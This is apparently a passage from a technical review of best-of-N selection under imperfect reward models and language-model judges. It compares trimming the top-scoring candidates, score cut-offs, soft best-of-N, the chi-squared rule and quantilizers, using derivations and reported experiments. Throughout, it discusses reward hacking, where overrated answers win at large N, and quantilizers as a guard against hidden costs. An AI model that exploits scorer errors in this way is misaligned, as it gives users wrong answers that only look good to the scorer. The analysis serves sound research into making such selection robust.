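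Part of the gap between the 71% and these results comes from where the turning point lies. The third section gave a rough formula for it, based on the differences in average score and in spread. With the reported averages for Skywork Qwen3 8B scoring answers by Llama 3 8B, the formula gives a turning point of around a hundred draws on GSM8K and thousands or more on MATH. On MATH answers by an older model, Pythia 12B, correct and wrong answers have almost the same spread, and the turning point is beyond any number of draws a system could make. These estimates are crude because they pool many problems and are very sensitive to small differences in spread.

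Another reason is that a larger spread doesn't always mean more high scores. On GSM8K, the scores of wrong answers stretch further below their average than above it for all six reward models. Some of the extra spread therefore comes from wrong answers with very low scores, which are never selected. A bell curve with the same spread would overestimate the number of overrated answers.

The steep falls at N = 8,192 also need careful interpretation. Yano and colleagues drew their batches from the same 10,000 answers each time. If no answer can appear twice in a batch, a batch of 8,192 contains the highest-scoring answer 82% of the time, so the end of the curve for any one problem depends mostly on whether that answer is correct. Some problems will show a sharp fall because of one overrated answer that a fresh set of 10,000 might not contain. The group also consists of problems with reward hacking,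 so its falling average measures how deep the fall is but not how common such falls are.

### Reconciling the two results

Gui and colleagues found almost no failures outside programming, while Yano and colleagues found signs of reward hacking in most of their mathematics problems. The number of replies per prompt (N) explains much of the difference. Even among the problems with reward hacking, the three Skywork models were no less accurate at N = 512 than at N = 32. Most of the drop in accuracy came after N = 2,048, so an experiment with 32 replies per prompt, or even 256, would have missed it.

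The two teams also averaged differently. Gui and colleagues tested whether the top scores were bad on average across a whole task. That average can hide bad top scores on a minority of problems, just as overall accuracy rose in the table while accuracy on some problems collapsed. These failures still matter to the users who asked those questions, and correcting them requires a way to identify the affected problems.

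The task also matters. All six bad combinations in PPE involved short Python programs, while Yano and colleagues' detailed figures on spread cover only mathematics. The two results do not contradict each other on the same kind of problem at the same N.

The two experiments overlap on Skywork Qwen3 4B, and their results for it agree. Gui and colleagues found that its accuracy on MATH was still rising at N = 256. Yano and colleagues found that it was the only one of their six reward models whose scores varied more among correct answers than among incorrect ones on both of their sets of MATH answers.

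The thirteen reward models in PPE date from 2024 or earlier, and both teams used fairly small language models to write the answers. Newer, stronger models could produce fewer wrong answers or more convincing ones, so these percentages are not reliable estimates of failure rates for current systems. The dependence on N is more likely to hold for current systems, because a rare defect takes many draws to appear with any model.

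### Judges that give several candidates the top score

Language-model judges often give different replies the same score, as the first section described for GPT-5, whereas reward models usually don't. Landesberg reports that these ties matter most among the highest-scoring candidates. In a sample of 500 prompts with four candidates each, at least two candidates shared the highest score 99% of the time, so the final choice was almost always partly random.

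Trimming can't separate tied candidates. If two of the four share the top score, discarding one at random leaves average quality unchanged. Discarding both means returning a candidate with a lower score, which lowers average quality if the judge's scores carry any information about quality.

The usual check on a judge, correlating its scores with reference scores across all prompts and candidates, can hide how poorly it chooses between replies to the same prompt. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among candidates for the same prompt. About three-quarters of the variation in GPT-5's scores, and four-fifths of that in the reference scores, was between prompts. A judge can achieve much of the overall correlation by identifying which prompts tend to get poor replies, but that doesn't help it choose between four replies to one prompt. GPT-5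 picked the best of the four 32% of the time, against 25% for a random choice.

Stretching the scale afterwards doesn't break the ties. Landesberg broke many of them by having the judge score each candidate five times and averaging the results, which cut ties for first place from 99% to 29%. But in the same sample, the judge's accuracy in picking the best candidate rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Many of the newly separated candidates must have ended up in the wrong order, so some of the ties reflected real uncertainty about which candidate was better.

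Direct comparisons worked well for choosing between two candidates, as the first section reported, but did worse than ordinary scores in a stricter test with four. The judge compared every pair, which takes six calls instead of four. Switching from scores to comparisons lowered the share of the possible improvement achieved from 26% to 12% with GPT-4.1 mini on 100 prompts, and from 80% to 69% with GPT-5 on 40 prompts. GPT-5's 80% is far above its 21% on the full set of 5,000 prompts, so such a small sample is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

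A better judge made a larger difference. On a shared set of 500 prompts, selection by Llama 3.3 70B achieved 19% of the possible improvement, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 69% for GPT-5.2.

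## What does discarding the top gain, and what does it cost?

A system can trim by rank or by cut-off. Trimming by rank discards the k highest-scoring of the N candidates and returns the highest-scoring of the rest. With N = 100 and k = 10, the system returns the candidate with the eleventh-highest score. Trimming by cut-off uses earlier data to set a maximum score in advance, then returns the highest-scoring candidate that doesn't exceed it. Unlike trimming by rank, a cut-off can discard a different number of candidates from each batch, such as two from one and nine from the next.

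No published experiment appears to have compared either rule with best-of-N on language-model outputs, so the case for trimming rests mostly on calculation. Unless a source is named, the figures below come from invented quality curves.

### Where trimming by rank lands on the quality curve

For trimming by rank to return a candidate at score quantile u, exactly k of the other N − 1 candidates must score higher and the remaining N − k − 1 must score lower. Each candidate lands above u with probability 1 − u and below it with probability u. Any of the N candidates could be the one returned, so the density at u is

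N · C(N−1, k) · u^(N−k−1) · (1 − u)^k

where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k candidates from N − 1. This is the Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. For k = 0 it reduces to N · u^(N−1), the density for best-of-N that Khalaf and colleagues and Gui and colleagues use.

The average quantile is (N − k)/(N + 1). If the system always discards the same share d of the batch, its standard deviation is roughly √(d(1 − d)/N), which shrinks towards zero as N grows. Average true quality then approaches Q(1 − d), a single point on the quality curve, provided the curve doesn't jump there.

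Best-of-N with a small N can reach the same average quantile as trimming, but its choices vary much more. Discarding the top 10 of 100 candidates and taking the next one gives an average quantile of 0.89, as does best-of-8. In nine batches out of ten, the trimmed choice lies between 0.84 and 0.94, while the best-of-8 choice lies between 0.69 and 0.99. Trimming can therefore avoid a bad region that best-of-8 often enters, but it needs 92 more candidates.

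### A worthless top 5%

Suppose that average quality equals the score quantile up to 0.95 and is zero above it. Best-of-N then has an average quality of

V(N) = N/(N + 1) · 0.95^(N+1)

This peaks at 0.62 with four candidates. It falls to 0.006 with 100, because 99.4% of batches contain candidates from the worthless region and best-of-N always picks one of them.

The formula for trimming by rank is similar. Multiplying the Beta density by u gives (N − k)/(N + 1) times the density for a batch with one extra candidate, so average quality is

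(N − k)/(N + 1) · P(at most k of N + 1 draws fall in the top 5%)

The next table gives the results for 100 candidates, along with those for a sound scorer, whose quality curve keeps rising to 1.

| Candidates discarded | Average quality, top 5% worthless | Average quality, top sound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.006 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 15 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
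| 20 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

A batch of 100 contains five worthless candidates on average, but 38% of batches contain six or more, and in those the system still returns a worthless one after discarding five. Only about 1% of batches contain more than ten, and ten is the best number to discard for this curve. The share of worthless candidates varies more in smaller batches. Discarding one candidate in ten gives an average quality of 0.73 with batches of 10 and 0.90 with batches of 1,000.

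A cut-off exactly at the 95th percentile does better than any of these, with an average quality of 0.94. It removes all the worthless candidates, however many there are, and none of the good ones. The best remaining candidate is on average about 1/(N + 1) below the cut-off, which gives 0.95 − 1/101 ≈ 0.94.

### Placing the cut-off

That result assumes the developer knows exactly where the 95th percentile is. In practice, the developer would have to estimate it from the scores of earlier replies. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes the error in such an estimate. If a developer ranks M independent replies to a prompt by score, the true quantile of the k-th lowest score follows the same Beta distribution as the k-th lowest of M uniform random numbers between 0 and 1.

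If the developer uses the sixth-highest of 100 earlier scores as the cut-off, there is a 38% chance that it lies above the true 95th percentile. A narrow band of worthless replies then passes the cut-off, and a batch of 100 new candidates often contains one of them. Average quality drops from 0.94 to about 0.70. Using 960 earlier replies to the same prompt, the size of the pools in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, raises the average only to just under 0.8.

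Leaving a margin works better than collecting more data. With the eleventh-highest of 100 earlier scores as the cut-off, average quality is about 0.88, the same as from discarding ten candidates by rank. The advantage of a cut-off over trimming by rank therefore depends on knowing precisely where the bad region begins.

A developer could get more data by combining replies to many prompts, but reward models give replies to some prompts higher scores overall than replies to others. *Poolwise* tested eighteen scorers on HelpSteer, a dataset of replies with human ratings, and found that differences between prompts accounted for 45% to 65% of the variation in scores. At 50%, the typical shift in scores between prompts is as large as the spread within a prompt.

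Suppose the scores for each prompt follow a bell curve, and the cut-off is right for an average prompt. If the scorer rates another prompt's replies one standard deviation higher, the cut-off removes the top 26% of those replies, and average quality with 100 candidates is 0.73. If the scorer rates the replies one standard deviation lower, the cut-off removes only the top 0.4%. Nearly every batch still contains a worthless candidate just below the cut-off, so average quality is 0.01.

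A new dataset can cause a similar problem. *Poolwise* set score thresholds that kept the top 30% of replies in one half of the HelpSteer prompts. The same thresholds kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but for five of six reward models they kept 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2, a later dataset. Trimming by rank avoids these problems because it compares only candidates for the same prompt.

### How likely must a bad top be?

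If quality keeps rising with score all the way to the top, discarding the ten highest-scoring of 100 candidates lowers the average quality of the selected candidate from 0.99 to 0.89. Best-of-8 would also average 0.89, so the other 92 draws provide no benefit.

A developer who doesn't know whether the top is sound has to weigh this loss against the possible gain. Let p be the probability that the top 5% is worthless. Discarding ten then gains 0.880 − 0.006, or 0.874, if the top is worthless and loses 0.099 if it is sound. The two balance when

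p · 0.874 = (1 − p) · 0.099

which gives p = 0.102. Discarding ten therefore beats best-of-100 once the chance of a worthless top exceeds about one in ten. The same calculation applies if p is the share of prompts with a worthless top and the system can't tell which prompts they are.

Discarding fewer candidates lowers the break-even point a little, to a minimum of 7.8% when six are discarded. A cut-off exactly at the 95th percentile breaks even at 5.1%, because it loses only 0.05 when the top is sound. These figures compare trimming only with best-of-100. A developer who is suspicious of the scorer could also draw fewer candidates.

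The break-even point is much higher if the top candidates are mediocre instead of worthless. If the top 5% has an average quality of 0.8, best-of-100 averages 0.80, and discarding the top ten raises that to 0.89. The gain is now slightly smaller than the possible loss, so trimming helps on average only if the chance of such a defect is above 53%.

Real scorers may fall well short of these thresholds. Only one of the 65 combinations that Gui and colleagues tested had a repairable defect. That is a reason not to trim by default with batches of 32, but it is little evidence about batches of several hundred.

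### If the bad region is larger or smaller

The developer may also be wrong about how much of the top is bad. The next table changes the share that is worthless, while keeping the batch at 100 candidates and the cut-off exactly at the 95th percentile.

| Worthless share | Best-of-100 | Discard 5 | Discard 10 | Cut-off at 95th percentile | Best number to discard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
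| None | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Top 1% | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 4 |
| Top 5% | 0.006 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 10 |
| Top 10% | below 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.005 | 16 |

Discarding too few candidates is usually a worse mistake than discarding too many. When the top 5% is worthless, discarding five instead of ten lowers average quality by 0.31, while discarding fifteen instead of ten lowers it by 0.04. The cut-off is especially sensitive to this mistake. If the bad region starts at the 90th percentile, the cut-off leaves half of it, and the system almost always returns one of the bad candidates that remain.

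When only the top 0.1% is worthless, 90% of batches contain no bad candidate. Discarding ten then does slightly worse than best-of-100 (0.891 against 0.895), so it isn't worth doing even if the developer is certain that the defect exists. When the top 1% is worthless, the break-even probability for discarding ten is 16%, because best-of-100 still does fairly well. The break-even probability is also 16% when the top 10% is worthless, because discarding ten often doesn't remove all the bad candidates.

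### The nearest experiments

The AI safety web page *Would it help to cut off the top few percent* discusses trimming for quantilizers, agents that choose at random among the highest-scoring share of their options. It concludes that trimming is plausibly helpful but has no provable guarantee. The example above illustrates the difficulty, since discarding the same ten candidates can raise average quality from 0.006 to 0.88 or lower it from 0.99 to 0.89.

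The closest thing to a direct test is *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which compared ways of choosing training data for direct preference optimisation. This method trains a model on pairs of replies, making it more likely to write the preferred reply and less likely to write the rejected one. Developers often draw several replies to each prompt and use the highest-scoring as the preferred reply and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. Xiao and colleagues also tried preferring the reply whose score was closest to two standard deviations above the average for that prompt. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of replies score higher than that.

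They trained versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs chosen from 400 replies per prompt, then tested the models on the 805 questions in AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each answer with a reference answer. The table gives the win rates, adjusted for answer length.

| Rejected reply | Highest-scoring reply preferred | Reply about two standard deviations above average preferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
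| Lowest-scoring | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Two standard deviations below average | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| One standard deviation below average | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Average | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| One standard deviation above average | 42.3% | 35.2% |

Skipping the top replies helped in two rows and hurt in three. The largest gain, 1.6 points, could be chance with 805 questions. In the same comparison with 200 replies per prompt, the win rates were 48.1% and 48.2%. The large loss in the bottom row is probably due to the smaller score gap between preferred and rejected replies, and has little to do with overrated replies. Choosing a lower-scoring preferred reply narrows that gap, and pairs with similar scores trained the model poorly throughout the experiment.

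Avoiding the lowest-scoring reply as the rejected one made a much clearer difference. With the highest-scoring reply as the preferred one, moving the rejected reply from the minimum to two standard deviations below the average score raised the win rate by 7.1 points. Under the usual method, the win rate had fallen from 45.2% with 5 replies to 42.0% with 400, mostly because of rejecting the lowest-scoring reply rather than preferring the highest-scoring one. Xiao and colleagues recommend preferring the highest-scoring of all the replies and rejecting the lowest-scoring of a random five.

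The experiment measures how well a model learns from pairs of replies, not the quality of the replies. A preferred reply can be slightly worse than another and still make a better training example. The results therefore give little support to trimming when selecting training data, and they don't directly address trimming when selecting answers for users.

Higher-scoring solutions can also make worse training data for reasons other than scorer error. In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four sets of solutions to the same set of about 34,000 mathematics problems. GPT-5.2's solutions had the highest average reward score, 1.88, and the small model's own correct solutions had the lowest, 1.47. With one training method, the model averaged 37.1% accuracy after training on its own solutions and 30.0% after training on GPT-5.2's.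 With ordinary fine-tuning, however, training on GPT-5.2's solutions gave slightly higher accuracy, 23.3% against 22.7%.

Qian and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to style, because the stronger model's compact notation was harder for the small model to learn from. Their experiment compares solutions from different sources, so it doesn't test whether the highest-scoring solutions from a single source are worse than the ones just below them, which would have to be true to justify trimming.

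Developers selecting web text for training usually keep the highest-scoring documents. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), a classifier scores each document by how much it resembles a curated collection, and developers train on only the top fraction. Models trained on smaller fractions did better on later tests. This is evidence that the scores were useful overall, but the experiment never removed the top documents, so a small group of overrated documents among them could have gone unnoticed.

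Another method, *XTC* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026), discards top choices while the model is writing. When at least two possible continuations exceed a set probability threshold, it removes all of them except the least likely. For example, if the threshold is 10% and three continuations have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12%, it removes the first two and keeps the third. When only one continuation exceeds the threshold, it changes nothing. Human raters preferred the resulting stories for creativity in 62% of comparisons and the ordinary ones in 21%. In a separate test with a larger model, applying the rule half the time lowered accuracy at following instructions by 1.7 points.

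The score here is the model's own probability, and the method is meant to avoid predictable writing. A very likely continuation may be dull without being wrong, so the creativity result is not evidence that the answers a reward model scores highest are overrated.

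## Do fewer draws or softer selection make trimming unnecessary?

Instead of discarding the highest-scoring candidates, a developer who distrusts their scores can have the system draw fewer candidates, or keep a large batch and choose partly at random among the better-scoring ones. Either change makes the system return overrated candidates less often, without the developer having to decide above what score to discard candidates.

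### Selection rules as weights

The table shows how likely each of four rules is to return each of the five answers about the price of the coat.

| Candidate | Score | Best-of-5 | Soft best-of-5 | Chi-squared rule | Quantile sampling, top three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C (wrong) | 7.8 | 100% | 82% | 67% | 33% |
| A (right) | 6.1 | 0 | 15% | 33% | 33% |
| B (right) | 4.0 | 0 | 2% | 0 | 33% |
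| E (right) | 3.2 | 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| D (wrong) | 2.3 | 0 | below 1% | 0 | 0 |

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced soft best-of-N, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ · score). With λ = 0 the choice is completely random, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-N. The table uses λ = 1. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proposes the chi-squared rule, which subtracts a threshold from every score, drops the candidates that fall below zero, and picks among the others in proportion to their remaining scores. Here the threshold is 4.45, which leaves C with 3.35 points and A with 1.65.

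To compare the rules on large batches, we define a rule's weight w(u) as how often it returns replies at score quantile u, divided by how often the model writes such replies.

| Rule | Weight at quantile u, where the score is s |
| --- | --- |
| Best-of-N | N · u^(N−1) |
| Soft best-of-N | e^(λs) / Z |
| Chi-squared rule | (s − c) / β above the threshold c, otherwise 0 |
| Quantile sampling from the top 1/M | M in the top 1/M, otherwise 0 |

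The constants Z and c make the weights average 1. The average true quality of the selected reply is then

∫₀¹ w(u) · Q(u) du

A batch of N candidates only approximates the exponential weights in the second row. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the largest weight is W, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the average score falls short of what the exact weights would give by at most a fraction (W − 1)/(W − 1 + N). For W = 40, the shortfall is at most 28% with 100 candidates and 4% with 1,000.

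Soft best-of-N, the chi-squared rule and quantile sampling all maximize the average score subject to a penalty for departing from the model's own distribution, but each uses a different penalty. The KL divergence gives the exponential weights of soft best-of-N. The chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared distance of the weights from 1, gives the chi-squared rule. A cap on the largest weight gives quantile sampling.

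The next table sets each rule so that the average quantile of its choice is 0.975, using the quantile itself as the score.

| Rule | Largest weight | Choices from the top 1% | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-39 | 39 | 32% | 2.69 |
| Soft best-of-N, λ = 40 | 40 | 33% | 2.69 |
| Chi-squared rule | 27 | 25% | 2.78 |
| Quantile sampling, top 5% | 20 | 20% | 3.00 |

Quantile sampling has the largest KL divergence from the model but relies least on the top 1%. Best-of-39 is almost identical to soft best-of-N with a large batch, so drawing fewer candidates can have nearly the same effect as softening the choice. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that capping the number of draws itself limits how far selection can move from the model.

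### How quantile sampling limits hidden costs

Quantile sampling comes from work on hypothetical AI agents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) describes Jessica Taylor's proposal for quantilizers, agents that choose their actions by quantile sampling. Taylor worried about goals that leave something out. For example, an agent told to make money on the stock market might crash the market if its score ignored crashes.

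Let c(y) be a cost of output y that the scorer doesn't see. It can be zero but not negative, and it averages C over the model's own outputs. Under quantile sampling from the top 1/M, no output is more than M times as likely as before, so

average cost = average of w · c(y) ≤ M · C

Sampling from the top 10% therefore multiplies the expected harm by at most 10, and sampling from the top 1% by at most 100. These bounds hold no matter which outputs are harmful. Taylor also shows that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher average score. If no output can have a weight above M, the average score is highest when the top 1/M gets the full weight M.

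Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 replies. Sampling at random from the top 5% makes any reply at most 20 times as likely, so it returns such advice at most once in 500. Best-of-20 has the same limit, but its average quantile is lower, at 0.952 against 0.975. The methods differ more in larger batches. If the dangerous advice scores highest, best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time, while a random pick from the top 500 of the same 10,000 candidates still returns it at most once in 500.

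How much the bound protects depends on how often the original model gives bad replies. If 5% of its replies are worthless and those replies get the highest scores, sampling from the top 5% returns only worthless replies. The bound allows this, because 20 times 5% is 100%. The bound also weakens quickly over a series of choices, and MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a robot makes 40 choices in a row, each from the top half of its options, a particular sequence of actions can become 2^40 (about a trillion) times as likely, which is too loose a bound to guarantee anything useful.

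A system can do quantile sampling without a large batch by drawing candidates one at a time and returning the first that passes a fixed score. If one in 20 passes, this takes 20 draws on average. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, use a similar procedure with small batches. They train the reward model on choices in which people can also reject every reply, so a score of zero separates replies people would accept from those they would reject. The system stops once a batch contains a candidate it scores as acceptable. The version meant for reliability returned 70% fewer unacceptable replies than best-of-N. Part of that reduction probably comes from letting the system give no answer, which ordinary best-of-N never does. An overrated reply can still pass the threshold.

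### The chi-squared rule and its guarantee

Huang and colleagues ask how much true quality any rule can guarantee when the scorer is imperfect. They measure scorer error by ε², the average squared difference between score and true quality over the model's replies. They also choose a better model as a standard of comparison, and measure how far it is from the original by

C = average, over the better model's replies, of (its probability of the reply / the original model's probability)

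If a model is right 10% of the time, and the better model writes only the correct replies in the same proportions, then C is 10.

Taylor's argument about hidden costs applies here with squared error as the cost. Best-of-N gives no reply a weight above N, so the average squared error of its winners is at most N · ε², and their average error is at most √N · ε. The average error can come close to this limit. Suppose a scorer is exact on 99% of replies and 0.1 too high on the 1% that score highest, so ε is 0.01. Best-of-100 then picks an overrated reply in 63% of batches, which makes the average error about 0.063, compared with a limit of 0.1.

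The number of draws, N, must therefore be large enough to find a good reply but small enough to limit the effect of scoring errors. Huang and colleagues prove that even with the best N, the worst-case loss of best-of-N relative to the better model shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The chi-squared rule guarantees a loss of at most about √C · ε, and no rule can guarantee less. Cutting the scorer's typical error by a factor of 1,000 would cut the guaranteed loss by a factor of 1,000 for the chi-squared rule but only 100 for best-of-N.

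The algorithm has two steps.

1. Draw N candidates and find the threshold c at which the weights max(0, score − c)/β average exactly 1. This only requires sorting the scores.
2. Draw N more candidates and consider them one at a time. Accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, and return the first one accepted. If none is accepted, return one further draw.

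In the coat example with β = 1, the threshold is 4.45. If 10 is the highest possible score, the largest possible weight is 5.55, so the system would accept a reply like C with probability 60% and one like A with probability 30%.

The loss is at most a constant times

√C · ε + β · C + ε²/β

A large β spreads the choice over many replies, which lowers quality when the scorer is right (the middle term). A small β concentrates the choice on the highest scores, where errors do more harm (the last term). Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal. The rule then needs roughly R/β candidates, where R is the highest possible score, and the guarantee still holds if more are drawn. Quality can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level. The developer also has to choose β without knowing ε or C.

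Huang and colleagues report that exponential weights can fail to meet this guarantee whatever the value of β, here the size of the KL penalty. When R/β = 20, the largest exponential weight can reach e^20, about 485 million, and accepting candidates one at a time takes about that many draws. The largest weight under the chi-squared rule would be around 20.

Huang and colleagues drew 20,000 replies to each question from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and scored them with four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single draw. Best-of-N used 8,192 candidates, and the chi-squared rule used the β that worked best.

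| Questions | Rule | OASST | Gemma | Llama | ArmoRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Chi-squared | +0.9 | +5.6 | +12.0 | +12.4 |
| | Best-of-8,192 | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | Chi-squared | −0.7 | +14.3 | +24.5 | +21.1 |
| | Best-of-8,192 | −5.6 | +7.6 | +25.4 | +16.2 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | Chi-squared | +3.4 | +18.4 | +41.5 | +26.7 |
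| | Best-of-8,192 | +3.3 | +15.4 | +41.7 | +21.7 |

The chi-squared rule did better in eight of twelve comparisons, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. The clearest difference was on GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model, where best-of-N did worse than a single draw. Only the chi-squared rule had its parameter adjusted to the results, which gave it an advantage. Best-of-N might also have avoided the losses with a well-chosen N.

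Huang and colleagues suspect that the gaps were small because every answer was either right or wrong. Then, if the better model writes only correct answers, it raises the probability of each by the same factor. Best-of-N has a much stronger guarantee when no reply's probability has to rise by a far larger factor than the others, and with a suitable N it is close to optimal.

### Win rate or average quality?

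Adam Block, who co-wrote that analysis, later reached a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rule. The two results are compatible because they use different measures of success and scorer error.

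Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate, the probability that the selected reply is truly better than a fresh draw from the model, with a tie counting as half. They measure scorer error by e, the share of pairs of replies that the scorer puts in the wrong order, again counting a tie on one side as half an error. The loss from best-of-N is then at most a constant times

N · e · log(1/e) + excess(N / log(1/e))

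where excess(M) is the part of the better model's probability that lies above M times the original model's. The first term is the harm from scorer errors and grows with N. The second is the harm from not finding good enough replies and shrinks with N. For some scorers and true qualities, every rule loses at least a constant times the smallest possible value of M · e + excess(M), which best-of-N nearly matches at its best N.

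Win rate doesn't measure how much better or worse a reply is. Suppose a rule returns replies that beat 95% of the model's output, except that one time in 100 it returns the worst reply the model can write. Its win rate is about 94%, whether that worst reply is a clumsy sentence or advice that could kill someone. Its average quality is lower in the second case. In the analysis by Huang and colleagues, the examples that make best-of-N look poor depend on rare replies of extreme quality, which barely affect a win rate.

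The two measures of scorer error differ in a similar way. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not e, which depends only on the order of the replies. If most replies are almost equally good, tiny errors can reverse the order of many pairs while the squared error stays close to zero. Sriraman and Block show that a small e guarantees nothing about average quality, because one misplaced reply could be arbitrarily bad.

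For right-or-wrong questions, both analyses support best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Ten more percentage points of accuracy always mean five more points of win rate, so the two measures rank selection rules the same way. For open-ended replies, a developer who mainly wants users to prefer the output can rely on win rate, but one who fears a few very harmful replies can't.

Best-of-N with too large an N still does badly on win rate, so Sriraman and Block looked for a rule that is safe at any N. They maximise the average score minus a penalty for the probability that exceeds M times the original model's. The solution is to sample from the model's replies with scores in the top 1/M, which is Taylor's quantilizer reached from a different starting point. In practice, the system draws N candidates and picks at random from the best N/M, rounded up. With 100 candidates and M = 20, it picks from the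 top five. With 20 or fewer, it is the same as best-of-N. The loss is at most a constant times

excess(M) + M · e + 1/N

Now N appears only in the last term, so more candidates can't weaken the guarantee. Sriraman and Block prove that the chi-squared rule can be arbitrarily worse than this when the goal is win rate. But they expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice, because their rule also needs tuning and performs about as well.

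The lower limits in both analyses also apply to trimming, because they hold for every rule that uses only candidates and scores. They assume that the developer knows how large the scorer's errors are on average but not where they are. If the errors could be anywhere, a candidate just below the cut-off is as suspect as one just above it. Trimming can beat these guarantees only when the developer knows that the errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring candidates.

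### Choosing how softly to select

To set N or λ well, a developer needs some measurements of true quality. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which takes a sample of replies with both scores and true qualities, converts the scores to quantiles, and looks for the setting at which average true quality stops rising. For soft best-of-N, this is the setting at which score and quality have zero covariance among the replies the rule selects. Raising λ shifts the choice toward higher scores, which helps only while higher-scoring replies among those selected tend to be better.

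For best-of-N, the condition is

∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + N · log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

In the last section's example, where quality equals the quantile up to 0.95 and is zero above it, the solution is N = 3.94, which rounds to 4, the same best N as before. The method can miss the best setting if the quality curve changes direction several times.

The same paper introduces Best-of-Poisson, which is best-of-N with a random number of candidates. The system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and uses that many candidates. Averaging the weights of best-of-N over these numbers gives

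w(u) = (μu + 1) · e^(μ(u − 1))

This is very close to weighting candidates exponentially by quantile. At the same average quantile, the two methods' KL divergences from the original model differ by at most 0.007. The developer gets nearly the ideal trade-off between score and KL divergence, with only one setting to choose.

Khalaf and colleagues tested these methods on 60,000 replies to a single prompt. They treated a reward model's scores as true quality, except among the top-scoring replies, where they reversed the relationship so that a higher score meant a worse reply. With the top 5% reversed and N at about 50 or more, soft best-of-N at its best λ achieved about 10% higher quality than best-of-N with the same N. Best-of-N with fewer candidates would also have avoided much of the damage. The test didn't include discarding replies above the 95th percentile, which would have removed the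 defect completely.

In a second test, Khalaf and colleagues used scorers with more natural faults. They trained reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. A larger reward model, AlpacaRM, supplied both the labels and the measure of true quality, and each scorer rated 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts. Where quality rose and then fell, best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson did best with a moderate number of candidates. Soft best-of-N with a suitable λ reached about the same peak and stayed there as the number of candidates grew. When a scorer was wrong throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which picks a reply at random.

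Softer selection therefore protected against too large an N but didn't clearly beat a well-chosen N. Gui and colleagues found similar results across 65 combinations of scorer and task. In the six where the top scores were bad, soft selection by rank and a limit on N chosen from separate data each improved accuracy over best-of-32 by 9.2 percentage points.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) also tested soft best-of-N in the robot control study mentioned in the first section. In 60 simulated tasks, a control model proposed 75 actions at a time, and a physics simulator scored each by predicting its effects over the next five steps. The researchers put one of three faults into that simulator. The table shows how often the robot completed the task without breaking a safety rule.

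| Fault in the scoring simulator | Best-of-75 | Soft best-of-75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Object positions off by about 10 cm | 44.5% | 45.8% |

A random pick succeeded 43.8% of the time. Each figure comes from 600 runs, so a gap of four points could be chance. The researchers also chose a different λ for each row after trying four values. Best-of-75 with a faultless simulator succeeded only 49.8% of the time, less often than soft selection did with two of the faulty simulators. If the gains are real, they can't come only from avoiding the faults the researchers introduced. Looking only five steps ahead may also make the highest score a poor guide.

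The right amount of softening depends on the scorer. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives limits on the loss from best-of-N and soft best-of-N. The limit for best-of-N grows with the scorer's largest error, and the limit for soft best-of-N is tighter when strong selection does harm. In the paper's experiment, softening helped with a weak reward model. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates how heavy the upper tail of the scores is for each prompt and moves between exponential and chi-squared weights accordingly. This did better than fixed rules of either kind on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. But exceptional replies can cause a heavy tail as well as scoring errors can, so the scores alone aren't enough to decide how cautious to be.

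### The most that these rules can achieve

In the example with a worthless top 5%, quantile sampling from everything above quantile a has an average quality of

(0.95² − a²) / (2 · (1 − a))

when a is below 0.95. This is highest at a = 1 − √(1 − 0.95²), or 0.688, which means picking at random from the top 31%. The average quality there is also 0.688. The table compares this with the other rules, each at its best setting. The chi-squared and exponential rules use the quantile as the score, with a very large batch.

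| Rule | Average quality |
| --- | --- |
| Soft best-of-N | 0.59 |
| Best-of-Poisson | 0.60 |
| Best-of-N | 0.62 |
| Chi-squared rule | 0.65 |
| Quantile sampling | 0.69 |
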